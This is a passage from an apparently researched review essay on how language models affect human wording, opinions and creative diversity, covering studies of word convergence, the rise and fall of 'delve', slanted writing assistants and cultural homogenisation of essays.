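Blevins averaged this measure of convergence over the 100 most common nouns that passed a filter for having synonyms. In English, ChatGPT's users scored 0.141, while people talking to other people scored 0.132 in a collection of everyday dialogues and about 0.10 in technical-support chats. ChatGPT scored 0.442 for convergence on its users, about three times their score. The pattern was similar for function words, such as pronouns and articles, with users at 0.035 and ChatGPT at 0.068. ChatGPT also converged more than its users in the other seven languages, but Blevins had human conversations for comparison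 only in English.

So users seem to align with ChatGPT about as much as people align with each other, which fits Wu and Cai's view that the old computer effect should weaken. But this measure can't show that the model changed anyone's vocabulary. People discussing recipes will keep using the word "recipe", whoever used it first. And because ChatGPT readily repeats its users' words, some apparent copying of the model may be users repeating themselves.

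Alignment also did not build up consistently as the conversations went on. It rose from turn to turn in some languages and fell in others. Blevins notes that Chen and colleagues, who used a different measure on 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, found that users grew more similar to the model in their use of personal pronouns but not in other features. Both results can be true, since steady alignment at every turn could still make two speakers more alike overall.

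### Do people align more with a model than with a person?

Only a few experiments have directly compared conversations with a chatbot and conversations with a person. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues, 2026), 78 university students of German looked for differences between pictures of a haunted house, once with a classmate and once with an OpenAI voice system. The researchers counted a word as adopted if the partner had said it first and the student hadn't used it in an earlier solo description.

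The voice system talked more than a classmate did and introduced more new words, an average of 80 compared with 36. Students adopted a smaller share of its words (9% compared with 16%), though not necessarily fewer words in total. After adjusting for how much each side had said, the researchers found no reliable difference between the partners.

The results for grammar were different. The researchers counted how often students used a pattern, such as a preposition followed by the right case, that their partner had recently used. When they counted only matches with the partner's last 15 patterns, students reused 5.2 from the voice system and 3.2 from a classmate. That difference remained after adjusting for the amount of speech. Over the whole conversation, the adjusted difference was not significant, so the effect may be short-lived. Each pattern also included a particular noun, so some of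 the reuse was repetition of whole phrases rather than of grammar alone. Students might have produced some of those phrases anyway, because both partners were describing the same kind of scene.

Other comparisons have found equal or weaker alignment with machines:

- Dunn and Cai (2025), in *Linguistic alignment of redundancy usage in human-human and human-computer interaction*, studied unnecessary detail, such as writing "the blue square" when there is only one square. Participants picked up this habit from their partner in all three experiments, and it made no detectable difference whether they thought the partner was a person or a computer.
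- Wu and Cai cite a 2025 experiment by Li in which the same human partner spoke with every participant. People reused the partner's sentence structures less when they believed they were talking to an AI.
- Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Syntactic complexity convergence in dialogue*, found that people talking to each other become more alike in how complex their sentences are. In conversations between people and language models, no single measure of complexity showed a significant effect, though a method that combined the measures did find a pattern.

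*Human Alignment* used a game in which two players try to arrive at the same word. People aligned differently with a language model than with a person, and their beliefs about their partner also affected how they aligned.

These comparisons show no sign that language models influence each user unusually strongly. If the models have a large effect on language, it more likely comes from their reach, because a great many people talk to a few models with similar habits. But the comparisons all measure what happens during a conversation, and uptake depends on whether the effect lasts afterwards.

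### When a writing assistant is taken away

People who write with a model see its style in their own sentences, which might teach them that style faster than a conversation would. To find out, researchers would need to take the model away and look at what people write next.

In the writing trial in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, people who only asked the model for advice, or used it like a search engine, wrote essays that were closer in meaning to unassisted essays than heavy users' essays were. Heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice, so they could evidently tell the model's style from their own. That doesn't show whether they would later adopt that style in their own writing, which the trial didn't test.

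Other experiments have removed an assistant and measured performance instead of wording. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people worked on arithmetic and reading comprehension with an AI's help for 10 to 15 minutes. Once they lost access to it, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. By contrast, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that people who had used an AI to analyse a problem kept some of their advantage when they then answered questions about it without help. The researchers avoid calling this learning, because the questions came immediately afterwards and were about the same task.

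Neither result is evidence about style, because a person can keep a skill learned from a model without keeping its phrases, or the reverse. Researchers could use the same design to study wording by comparing people's unassisted writing from before and after a period of using a model.

### What a study lasting months would need

None of the experiments described here followed speakers for months. A study that did would need to record each person's speech before they first used the chatbot, and then regularly afterward when they weren't using it. Some of the later recordings should involve unfamiliar listeners and topics unrelated to the chats, so that people have no reason to reuse words that worked in an earlier task.

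A study of this question would need the text of the chats, not just the hours of use, because two people can spend the same time with a chatbot and see quite different words. The logs should show how often the model used each word and who used it first, since a model that mirrors its user repeats words the user already knew. Participants would also have to report what else they read and whom they talk to, because they could pick up the same words second-hand.

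Logs alone couldn't show whether chatbots change people's word choice, because people who like formal words may use chatbots more. Researchers could solve this by randomly assigning participants to assistants that prefer different synonyms, as Yakura and colleagues did for a single session. A third group whose assistant avoids both words would provide the missing baseline, and a fourth group that talks to people would show whether chatbots have a different effect than people do. The study should test rarer words like "delve" as well as everyday pairs.

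Rare words are difficult to study in free speech. In the earlier podcasts that Anderson and colleagues studied, "delve" appeared about three times per million words. At that rate, a researcher would have to record more than three million words from one speaker to expect ten uses. A study would therefore have to combine counts for many words, recruit many speakers, or use pictures and questions that give people a reason to choose between synonyms.

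The most informative recordings would be those made a day, a week and several months after the researchers switched off the assigned words, because they would show how long the difference between the groups lasted. If it disappeared within a day, priming or habits tied to the task would be enough to explain it. If it lasted for months without further exposure, that would be good evidence of entrenchment.

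## Why have some of the words declined again?

"Delve" began to decline in scientific abstracts within weeks of the first posts about it. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million arXiv papers submitted between 2018 and 2024. "Delve" peaked in the first three months of 2024 and fell from April, as did "intricate". Other words that ChatGPT favours, such as "significant" and "additionally", kept rising.

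Later data show the same split. Thelwall and Kousha found "delve" in 0.5% of MDPI articles in 2021, 4.9% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025. Thirty of their 80 terms became less common in 2025, compared with four in 2024. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) covers 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. Over the same years, "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23.

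In podcasts, "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024. Yakura and colleagues found that in the last six months of their data, up to April 2026, its use was below the counterfactual by 15% in science and technology podcasts, 11% in education, 30% in business and 35% in the mixed sample. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their counterfactuals in science and technology.

The decline has three likely explanations, and more than one may be true. Newer models may use "delve" less, authors may remove it from text that a model wrote, and people may avoid it in their own speech and writing because it now sounds like ChatGPT.

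### Newer models use "delve" less

In Yakura and colleagues' editing test, each newer GPT model added "delve" to arXiv abstracts less often than the one before. The last column below is again based on an invented figure of 0.1% for the share of original abstracts that contained the word.

| Model | Date of version tested | Odds ratio for "delve" | Share of edited abstracts with "delve" |
|---|---|---|---|
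| GPT-3.5-turbo | November 2023 | about 380 | 28% |
| GPT-4-turbo | April 2024 | about 100 | 9% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 40 | 4% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 0.7 | 0.07% |

Authors who switched from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o would have published the word "delve" far less often, though GPT-4o still overused it. GPT-5 removes the word slightly more often than it adds it, and no longer overuses most of the other early marker words either.

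Changes in models also explain shifts in the use of words that few readers would associate with AI. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, had models from four developers rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The newer models had dropped "delve" and "intricate". They also differed from older ones in how often they used "together", which became rarer in real arXiv abstracts and then quickly more common. Authors have little reason to avoid "together" for fear of sounding like a machine, so a change in models better explains the shift. "Furthermore" rose sharply in arXiv abstracts and then returned almost to its earlier trend. Most of the models use it heavily, but GPT-5 nano does not.

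### Did authors start avoiding it?

Geng and Trotta argue that new models can't explain the first decline. Researchers published lists of suspicious words in March and April 2024, and use of the words began to fall in April, but GPT-4o came out only in May. They overlook GPT-4-turbo, which was available by April and already added "delve" much less often than GPT-3.5-turbo. Still, many authors would have had to switch models within a few weeks to cause such a sudden decline, so the timing favours the explanation that authors were avoiding the listed words.

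An author who still wants a model's help can tell it to avoid certain words. When Geng and Trotta asked GPT-4o-mini to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", it used those words less often but did not stop using them.

Authors can also remove the words when they edit. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants revised model-written text to match their own style and occasionally removed words associated with language models. "Delve" appeared in none of the texts, so the study provides no direct evidence about that word. Scientists worried about reviewers might also look harder for such words than these participants, who were editing for style.

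### Famous and little-known markers

If authors avoid words because of their reputation, the well-known markers should become less frequent while the little-known ones keep rising. Geng and Trotta roughly measured how well known the words were by counting citations to the papers that had highlighted them. Two papers that highlighted words such as "intricate", "pivotal" and "realm" had 87 and 58 citations, while their own earlier paper, which highlighted "significant" and "crucial", had 11. The words highlighted in the first two papers became less frequent, while "significant" kept rising.

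This is consistent with authors avoiding words they know as markers of language-model text, but the words differ in more than how well known they are. "Significant" is so common in science that even a reader who knew it was a marker would hardly find it suspicious. Many authors may also have learned about "delve" from social media, which citation counts don't measure.

Kosch and colleagues doubt that avoidance explains the decline at CHI, because only some of the well-known markers declined. They think it is more likely that newer models stopped producing those words. The word "underscore" supports their doubts, since researchers had also named it as a sign of ChatGPT.

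The long dash is an even better-known sign. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) describes it as increasingly making readers ask whether a person wrote a text alone, yet reports that it became more common in medRxiv preprints. At CHI, dashes used as punctuation rose from 1.21 per 1,000 words in 2025 to 2.08 in 2026, the highest rate in the conference's history. The count includes dashes typed in several ways, so a change in typesetting doesn't explain the rise, but this is only one year's increase.

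Authors therefore don't consistently avoid famous markers, though some may still avoid "delve", which is easier to replace than a punctuation habit. The other explanation also doesn't easily account for "underscore", which kept rising while GPT-5 stopped overusing most of the early markers. Authors may be using other models that use it often. Or, as Thelwall and Kousha suggest, some authors may have learned such words from models or published papers and now use them without help.

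### Below the old level in speech

A change in models could bring "delve" back to its old level in edited text, or slightly below it, because GPT-5 removes some of the "delves" that authors wrote themselves. This explanation is less convincing for podcasts, because if speakers were only losing a habit they had picked up from ChatGPT, their use of the word should return to the level expected without ChatGPT and stay there.

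The 35% gap in the mixed sample points to speakers avoiding "delve" rather than copying GPT-5's low use of it. Even if every speaker matched GPT-5, they would say the word only about 30% less often than before ChatGPT, using the arXiv figure as a guide. And other words that ChatGPT avoids haven't become less common in podcasts. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people drop words associated with AI because word choice signals authenticity and group membership.

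The evidence for this is limited, partly because nobody asked the speakers why they chose their words. The 95% interval for the mixed sample runs from 57% to 7% below the counterfactual, and the placebo test gives a 5% probability of so large a gap arising by chance. By then, the counterfactual also extends more than three years beyond the data used to build it.

Use of "delve" had never clearly risen in the mixed sample, so if the later fall is real, some people who would have said the word without ChatGPT have probably stopped saying it.

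"Showcase" differs in that it returned to its old level in CHI papers by 2026 but remained elevated in science and technology podcasts. This may be because models no longer insert the word into papers, while speakers who had already picked it up still use it. The comparison is loose because CHI authors and podcasters are different people discussing different topics.

### The cost to people who already used the words

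By Thelwall and Kousha's method, "delve" was weaker evidence of a model's help in 2025 than in 2024. At CHI, the word was no more frequent in 2026 than in 2022, so the same reasoning would attribute almost none of its use to models. A reviewer who learned to distrust "delve" in 2024 and still does may now be suspecting mostly people who chose the word themselves.

Second-language writers have particular reason to worry because many use models to translate their drafts, as Holzwarth and colleagues note. Thelwall and Kousha warn that reviewers could mistake this legitimate help for misconduct. Yakura and colleagues argue that readers may also come to associate the marker words with low skill or careless use of AI, so people who use models to help them write formal English could face a new stigma. They did not measure this effect.

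Kosch and colleagues cite evidence that detection software wrongly flags writing in non-dominant varieties of a language. Geng and Trotta cite research that found experienced ChatGPT users can recognise its writing accurately, so these users are probably also better at removing signs of it from their own text. Suspicion may then fall more heavily on people with less practice, including some who never used a model.

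There is little direct evidence of how readers judge an author who uses a marker word, apart from Juzek and Ward's first rating study, in which "delve" seemed to count against an abstract. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), a paper on how people identify AI writing, cites Lepp and Smith's *"You Cannot Sound Like GPT"*, which is about language discrimination in computer science publishing. It also cites a 2025 Salon essay, *AI Can't Have My Em Dash*, so not everyone is willing to give up a habit just because models share it.

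### Word lists go out of date

Kosch and colleagues tested 17 published marker words on the CHI papers. Eleven had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only six were still at that level in 2026. Anyone relying on the words that fell would conclude that authors were giving up language models.

In astronomy, the opposite seems to have happened. In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) estimated both the share of 207,111 papers that were assisted and the number of extra marker words in the assisted ones. Word counts alone can't separate these two quantities. If marker words are 1.5 times as common as expected, half the papers might use them at twice the normal rate, or a fifth at 3.5 times. Saad and Ting therefore used 392 papers whose authors had disclosed help from a model as a guide to what assisted writing looks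 like.

The estimated share of papers written with help from language models rose from 20% in 2024 to 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. Meanwhile, the rate of marker words in these papers fell from 3.5 times the expected level in 2023 to 1.5 times in 2026. The researchers who made these estimates attribute the fall to authors adapting, but newer models could also have caused it.

The exact figures are uncertain. The 2025 estimate rises to as much as 80% under other assumptions about how often people would have used the words without models. A simpler calculation in the same paper gives about three times the expected level of marker words in disclosed papers in 2026, twice the figure from the full model. But the number of marker words per paper can clearly fall while more papers are written with a model's help.

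Someone who stops saying "delve" because it sounds like ChatGPT has been influenced by a language model, just like someone who picked the word up from ChatGPT. So a decline in such words doesn't show that models have less influence on people's own language either.

#### Renewing the list

One way to update a list is to search recent writing for new markers. Saad and Ting looked for words that, in 2023 and 2024, rose at least 60% above their earlier trend in all eight branches of astronomy. They required a rise in every branch because a word tied to a new discovery would rise in only some of them. They then tested the resulting 34 words on papers from 2025 and 2026, which they had not used to choose the words. Thirty-two were still more than 20% above the expected level.

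Geng, Dong and Poibeau measure how much each model changes the frequency of many words, then look for the mixture of human writing and model output that best matches real abstracts. In an invented example, an older model uses "together" half as often as people do and "furthermore" three times as often, while a newer one uses "together" twice as often and "furthermore" equally often. If real abstracts use "together" 1.1 times and "furthermore" 1.4 times as often as expected from human writing alone, the best match is 60% human writing and 20% from each model. As with other mixture estimates, the result depends on the models and requests tested.

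Newer models can have habits that older lists of marker words don't cover, such as the frequent "rather than" that Zamaraeva and colleagues found in recent models. Lee found that Korean marker words depend more on a model's year than on its developer, and recommends publishing tables of word frequencies instead of fixed lists so that other researchers can select new markers later.

Changes in the use of very common words may last longer, because few authors would think to avoid "of" or "is". Kosch and colleagues trained a program to date CHI papers using only such function words. Given one paper from 2021–2023 and one from 2024–2026, it would identify the later one about 86% of the time, compared with 58% in a similar test around 2014. This shows that the style changed, but models may not have caused all of the change, because words in CHI papers had already started getting longer in 2021.

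#### Comparing one year with another

Changing the word list makes it harder to compare years. When Saad and Ting replaced their borrowed list with one drawn from astronomy papers, the estimate for 2025 rose from 67% to 80% under the same assumptions about the old trend. If they had used the first list for one year and the second for the next, use would have seemed to jump by 13 percentage points even if no author had changed behaviour. Researchers can avoid this by applying both lists to the same years and recalculating earlier estimates.

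Longer papers can also create a false trend, because they are more likely to contain any given word. Saad and Ting applied Holzwarth and colleagues' method to neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift" in full astronomy papers. It estimated that 51% of the papers were model-assisted, although there is no reason to expect models to favour those words. Counting uses per thousand words removes most of this error.

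## Do language models change opinions and ideas as well as wording?

Most experiments on whether language models change opinions and ideas examine text that people wrote with a model's help. Such text can express a view its author doesn't hold. Only a few experiments test people afterwards, without the model.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations from a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against social media.

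People writing alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences. Those whose assistant favoured social media were 2.04 times as likely to argue this, and an assistant critical of social media had a similar effect in the opposite direction. The 2.04 comes from a logistic regression, so it is probably a ratio of odds, which would put the share of such sentences in the favourable group at about 44% rather than 57%. Convenience explains part of the change, because people who finished quickly followed the assistant more closely. But the effect remained among people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences.

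Participants then answered a survey without the assistant. Of those who had written with the favourable assistant, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Researchers often express such effects in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium. The effect on the posts was about 0.5. The effect on people's own answers was less than half as large, at 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

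*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by some of the same researchers, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 1,485 people write about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, another received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, and a third read a list of the model's arguments before writing. Afterwards, people who had received suggestions were almost half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than people who had written alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole shift.

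About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, yet their opinions shifted too. They chose to ignore the suggestions, so they weren't a random group. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, this group probably started out further from the model's position than average, which makes the shift more convincing.

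The other experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with a slanted assistant, this time GPT-4, moved from their earlier answers towards its position, while people who wrote alone did not.

#### Did warnings help?

The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and told others about it right afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift, according to Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Participants rarely noticed the bias on their own. Roughly three quarters of those who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

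These experiments are good evidence that a slanted assistant can change a person's stated opinion for at least a few minutes, but they don't show how long the change lasts. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their views to match what they have just written, or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily. If ease of recall is the cause, the effect could fade quickly.

The assistants were also slanted on purpose, so the results show that a biased model can shift opinions, but not whether ordinary models do. A shift in opinion is also different from homogenisation. If everyone moved half a point in the same direction, the average opinion would change but people would disagree as much as before. Naaman does warn in Science News, however, that AI can homogenise thoughts as well as words.

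### When a model edits the argument

A model can also change what a text argues without being told to take sides. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, by Abdulhai and colleagues, reports a writing trial in which 100 Americans wrote essays on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" Forty-five wrote without a model, and 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. The share of essays that stayed neutral was 69% higher among heavy users than among people without a model.

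The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants decided how much to use it. People with no firm view on money may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, which would produce the same result. The trial also compared essays, so it can't show whether anyone's own opinion became more neutral. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative than the control group rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

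A separate test avoids the problem that people choose whether to use a model. In 2021, 86 university students wrote essays on self-driving cars, received expert feedback and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

The researchers compared meanings by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were asked only to make minimal edits or correct the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Asked to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku changed this tentative objection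 to conditional support, writing that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

Embeddings also reflect style, so part of the common movement may come from the models' formal tone. The evidence that models change an author's conclusion comes from a qualitative reading of the essays, which doesn't show how often this happens. The wording certainly changed a lot. On a scale from 0 (the same words in the same proportions) to 1, the students' revisions typically differed from their drafts by 0.2 to 0.3. Claude Haiku changed meaning the least of the three models, but its general revisions still differed from the drafts by 0.48 on average.

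Changes in a text can matter even if nobody's opinion changes. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 18,000 peer reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Each paper had one review that detection software classed as human and one classed as machine-written. The machine-written reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13. They were more than twice as likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work, and less likely to comment on the clarity of the writing. If reviewers rely on models, a conference may select papers by somewhat different standards.

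### Indian essays with American suggestions

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested whether a model pulls writers towards one culture. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and to email their boss asking for leave. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

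The researchers used embeddings to measure how similar the Indian and American essays were. Average similarity was 0.48 when both groups wrote without suggestions and 0.54 when both had them, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. To see which group's writing had changed more, they compared assisted essays from each country with unassisted essays from the other. Suggestions increased the similarity of Indian essays to unassisted American essays by 0.22 standard deviations, and that of American essays to unassisted Indian essays by 0.12.

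A program trained to identify the writer's country from an essay was right for 90.6% of unassisted essays and 83.5% of assisted ones. Its accuracy on the emails, which don't call for any mention of food or festivals, fell from 82.9% to 60%, so the change went beyond subject matter. One participant writing without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali, while an essay written with suggestions described lights, sweets and "joyous celebrations".

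The statistical tests overstate the certainty of the results because they treat nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as independent when only 118 people wrote them. Some of the similarity is also unsurprising, since the model supplied about half the text of the Indian participants' assisted essays. Participants showed little sign of changing their preferences. Three Indians with suggestions chose sushi and none without suggestions did, but the share who chose Christmas barely differed (12.5% and 13.9%). Nobody wrote another essay without the model afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether they kept the style.

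The Indian writers also benefited from the suggestions. They finished each task about 35% faster, and the range of words within their essays rose to the American level. So a writer's vocabulary can become more varied while the differences between writers shrink.

### Better ideas that resemble each other

Experiments on creative work also often find that a model helps each person produce something better, but that people who use the same model produce similar things. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, describes an experiment by Lee and Chung in which people who used ChatGPT had ideas that raters judged more creative. A later analysis of the same data measured how much the ideas overlapped. In the most extreme case, a toy design task, only 6% of the ideas from people with ChatGPT were unlike anyone else's, compared with 100% of the ideas from people without it.

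Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, worked out how variety depends on the number of users. They define collective diversity as the average difference between two answers picked at random. If a share x of people use the same model, both answers come from unassisted people with probability (1 − x)², both from assisted people with probability x², and one from each with probability 2x(1 − x). The diversity of the whole collection is therefore

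D(x) = (1 − x)² D_human + x² D_AI + 2x(1 − x) D_mixed

where D_mixed is the average difference between an assisted answer and an unassisted one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that D_human is 1, D_AI is 0.7 and D_mixed is 0.95. When half the people use the model, diversity is 0.9, and when everyone does, it is 0.7. The second half of the population to adopt the model does twice as much damage as the first. If assisted answers differ enough from unassisted ones, the earliest users even add variety, because the model's ideas are still new to the group.

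Nguyen and colleagues asked participants to write very short stories or explain strange events, such as stars disappearing one by one, and collected 50 answers for each task and way of working. People working alone suggested a passing cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy, and an artist erasing an illusion. Three sample answers from the model all involved dark matter or something like it. As more people used the model, average quality rose and diversity generally fell. Diversity fell fastest when people copied the model's answer, and more slowly when they edited its draft or had it finish theirs.

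Comparisons of people working alone with models working alone exaggerate how much variety is lost when people use models normally. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) combines five such datasets and finds that the models' ideas were less varied than people's in all five, by 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites work by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's essays did.

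#### Who has the idea?

The loss seems to depend on whether the model supplies the idea or helps to express it. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to invent metaphors. Some worked alone, some received suggestions for both the metaphor and a short explanation of it, and some wrote their own metaphor and received help only with the explanation. The table gives the average similarity between each metaphor and the others in its group, so a higher number means less variety.

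| Writers | No AI | AI suggests metaphors | AI helps only with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Suggested metaphors clearly reduced the variety of people's metaphors, while help with the explanation had no detectable effect on it. Without AI, the non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than the native speakers'. That difference was no longer detectable among people who received suggested metaphors, but the experiment was not precise enough to show that the suggestions had reduced it.

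When Dong and Yakura measured the metaphors and explanations together, the texts from both AI groups were more alike than those from people working alone. So AI help with the explanation left people's ideas varied but made their prose more uniform.

The non-native speakers with AI could use their own language and have the result translated, and 84 of 228 did so. Their metaphors were the most varied among writers with AI, though Dong and Yakura treat this comparison as exploratory. A model that translates may therefore help people contribute ideas they would find hard to develop in English.

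*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) summarises a review of the field in which Boussioux and colleagues also conclude that the source of the idea matters. There is similar evidence in *Timing Matters* (2025), where 30 people used a model from the start of a task and 30 used it only after listing their own ideas. The ideas of those who started with the model overlapped more with the model's, by 0.75 standard deviations. The variety of participants' ideas did not differ significantly between the groups, but with only 30 people in each, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

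Individuals may still prefer to get their ideas from the model. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, 351 independent raters gave higher marks to metaphors from people who had received suggestions. A writer who wants high marks therefore has a reason to use suggestions, even though they make everyone's output more alike.

Better-designed tools can recover some of the variety. Nguyen and colleagues found that diversity fell less when people developed their ideas with the model in smaller steps, or when the system used a mix of models and personas. Changing the prompt seems to help less. In *IDEAFix* (2026), some prompts made a model's individual ideas more unusual, but different models' ideas still clustered around digital technology.

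### After the assistant is gone

Almost all these results describe work that people did with a model, but *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports what happened when people went back to working alone. University-educated participants thought of new uses for everyday objects and new features for products, some with ChatGPT and some without. ChatGPT made people's ideas more creative, but that benefit disappeared when they lost access to it. Even a month later, though, their ideas were still more alike than those of participants who had never had it.

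This is the most direct evidence that a model can narrow people's own ideas, but it doesn't show that the participants had come to think alike in general. If the later tasks resembled the earlier ones, participants could have remembered some of ChatGPT's suggestions, which would make their answers similar without affecting how they approach a new problem.

Evidence from chess, which covers a longer period but doesn't involve language models, shows that good advice from a shared source can improve people's play while making it more similar. *AI and jobs* describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 players who used AI to analyse their games. The feedback improved their play, but players across the platform converged on similar openings.

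### A review's evidence and its forecasts

In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review research on language, perspective and reasoning. They argue that models favour common patterns because they learn to predict likely text, and that people who rely on the same few models will absorb those patterns.

Their evidence is strongest for language. They cite studies in which models' texts were less varied than people's, and others in which writing on Reddit and in scientific papers became more uniform. Their evidence about perspectives comes partly from the 2023 experiment with slanted assistants and from Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of Indian and American writers. Only the experiment with slanted assistants measured people's opinions after they had stopped using the model.

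There is less evidence on reasoning. Sourati and colleagues cite an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who wrote essays with a model showed weaker connections between brain regions and remembered less. That may mean they put in less effort, but it doesn't show that they reasoned more like one another. Sourati and colleagues also suggest that people may come to treat the step-by-step explanations that models produce as the correct way to reason, but they cite no experiment that tests this.

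Their broader claims are forecasts. They warn that shared models could lead to "a collapse of conceptual variation" across the world, and that the loss could compound as developers train new models on older models' output. The experiments make some narrowing plausible, but they also suggest that it depends on how people use a model, such as whether they ask it what to think or decide what to argue before asking for help with a paragraph.

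Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks long-term studies of how people's memory, abstraction and reasoning change. The one-month follow-up with ChatGPT measured only the variety of ideas on creative tasks. To test the forecasts, researchers would need to follow people for years and give them unfamiliar problems to solve without a model.

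## Can word counts stand in for influence on thought?

Researchers can count words in millions of papers and podcasts, but nobody has comparable records of what people believed before and after they began using language models. Researchers may therefore be inclined to treat changes in wording as a sign of changes in belief. Yakura and colleagues come close to this when they write that changes in spoken vocabulary may be an "early indicator" of ChatGPT's effect on human culture, which they consider hard to measure directly.

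The idea that word counts can stand in for influence on thought has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that when people start using a model's words without its help, this shows that something is passing from the model to people, either directly or through others. The strong version adds that the more of a model's words people pick up, the more the model has influenced their beliefs or reasoning. Anyone who reads the rise of "delve" as a measure of how far ChatGPT has changed people's minds relies on the strong version. Yakura and colleagues argue for the weak one and leave open whether "more consequential associations and thinking patterns" spread in the same way.

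There is good evidence that language models influence people's word choice. In the synonym experiment, a chatbot changed which words people used a few minutes later, and the podcast data suggest that something similar happened outside the laboratory. But this evidence can't establish that the models influence what people think, because that would require a link between a person's words and her beliefs.

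### Why the words are worth counting

Word counts have a major advantage over surveys because researchers can apply them to the past. They can still get a 2019 baseline from recordings made that year, but it is too late to survey people in 2019.

Surveys also depend on people noticing that something has influenced them. Few people in the synonym experiment noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary, and people whose opinions shifted after writing with a slanted assistant rarely noticed its slant. A survey would probably miss both kinds of change.

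This similarity is also the best reason to think words and opinions might spread through the same channel. Yakura and colleagues point out that people normally judge what they hear by its source, for example by how often that source has been right before. They suggest that such checks may work less well on a chatbot, which answers everyone in the same authorless voice. If people adopt its words without checking them, they might also adopt its associations. For example, someone might come to connect working from home with loneliness because a model usually mentions them together.

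Yakura and colleagues cite research in which people readily deferred to algorithms on tasks that require skill, but resisted them on matters tied to their identity. Many people care much more about their politics than about whether they say "mug" or "cup", so they may check a model's opinions more carefully than its words. This checking evidently doesn't always work, since slanted assistants have shifted people's opinions on political questions.

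### Words without opinions, and opinions without words

Word counts are an unreliable measure of influence on thought because people can change their vocabulary without changing their minds, or adopt a chatbot's opinions without its vocabulary. Someone who switches from "cup" to "mug" hasn't changed her mind about anything, though the switch could be misread as a sign that she had. A man who has read that "delve" sounds like ChatGPT may avoid the word while taking the chatbot's advice on how to vote, and a word count would miss that influence. His colleague may have picked up "delve" in meetings without ever having used a chatbot, and would be wrongly counted as someone whose thinking a chatbot had changed.

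Counts can also mislead over time. The use of "delve" in podcasts has recently fallen, but speakers may be avoiding the word, so the drop doesn't show that ChatGPT's influence on them has disappeared.

Picking up a machine's words also does not mean that a person likes it. Scheinberg and colleagues found that, among 55 of the German learners they studied, the share of the voice system's words that a student adopted did not predict how satisfied the student was with the conversation.

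#### Does vocabulary shape thought?

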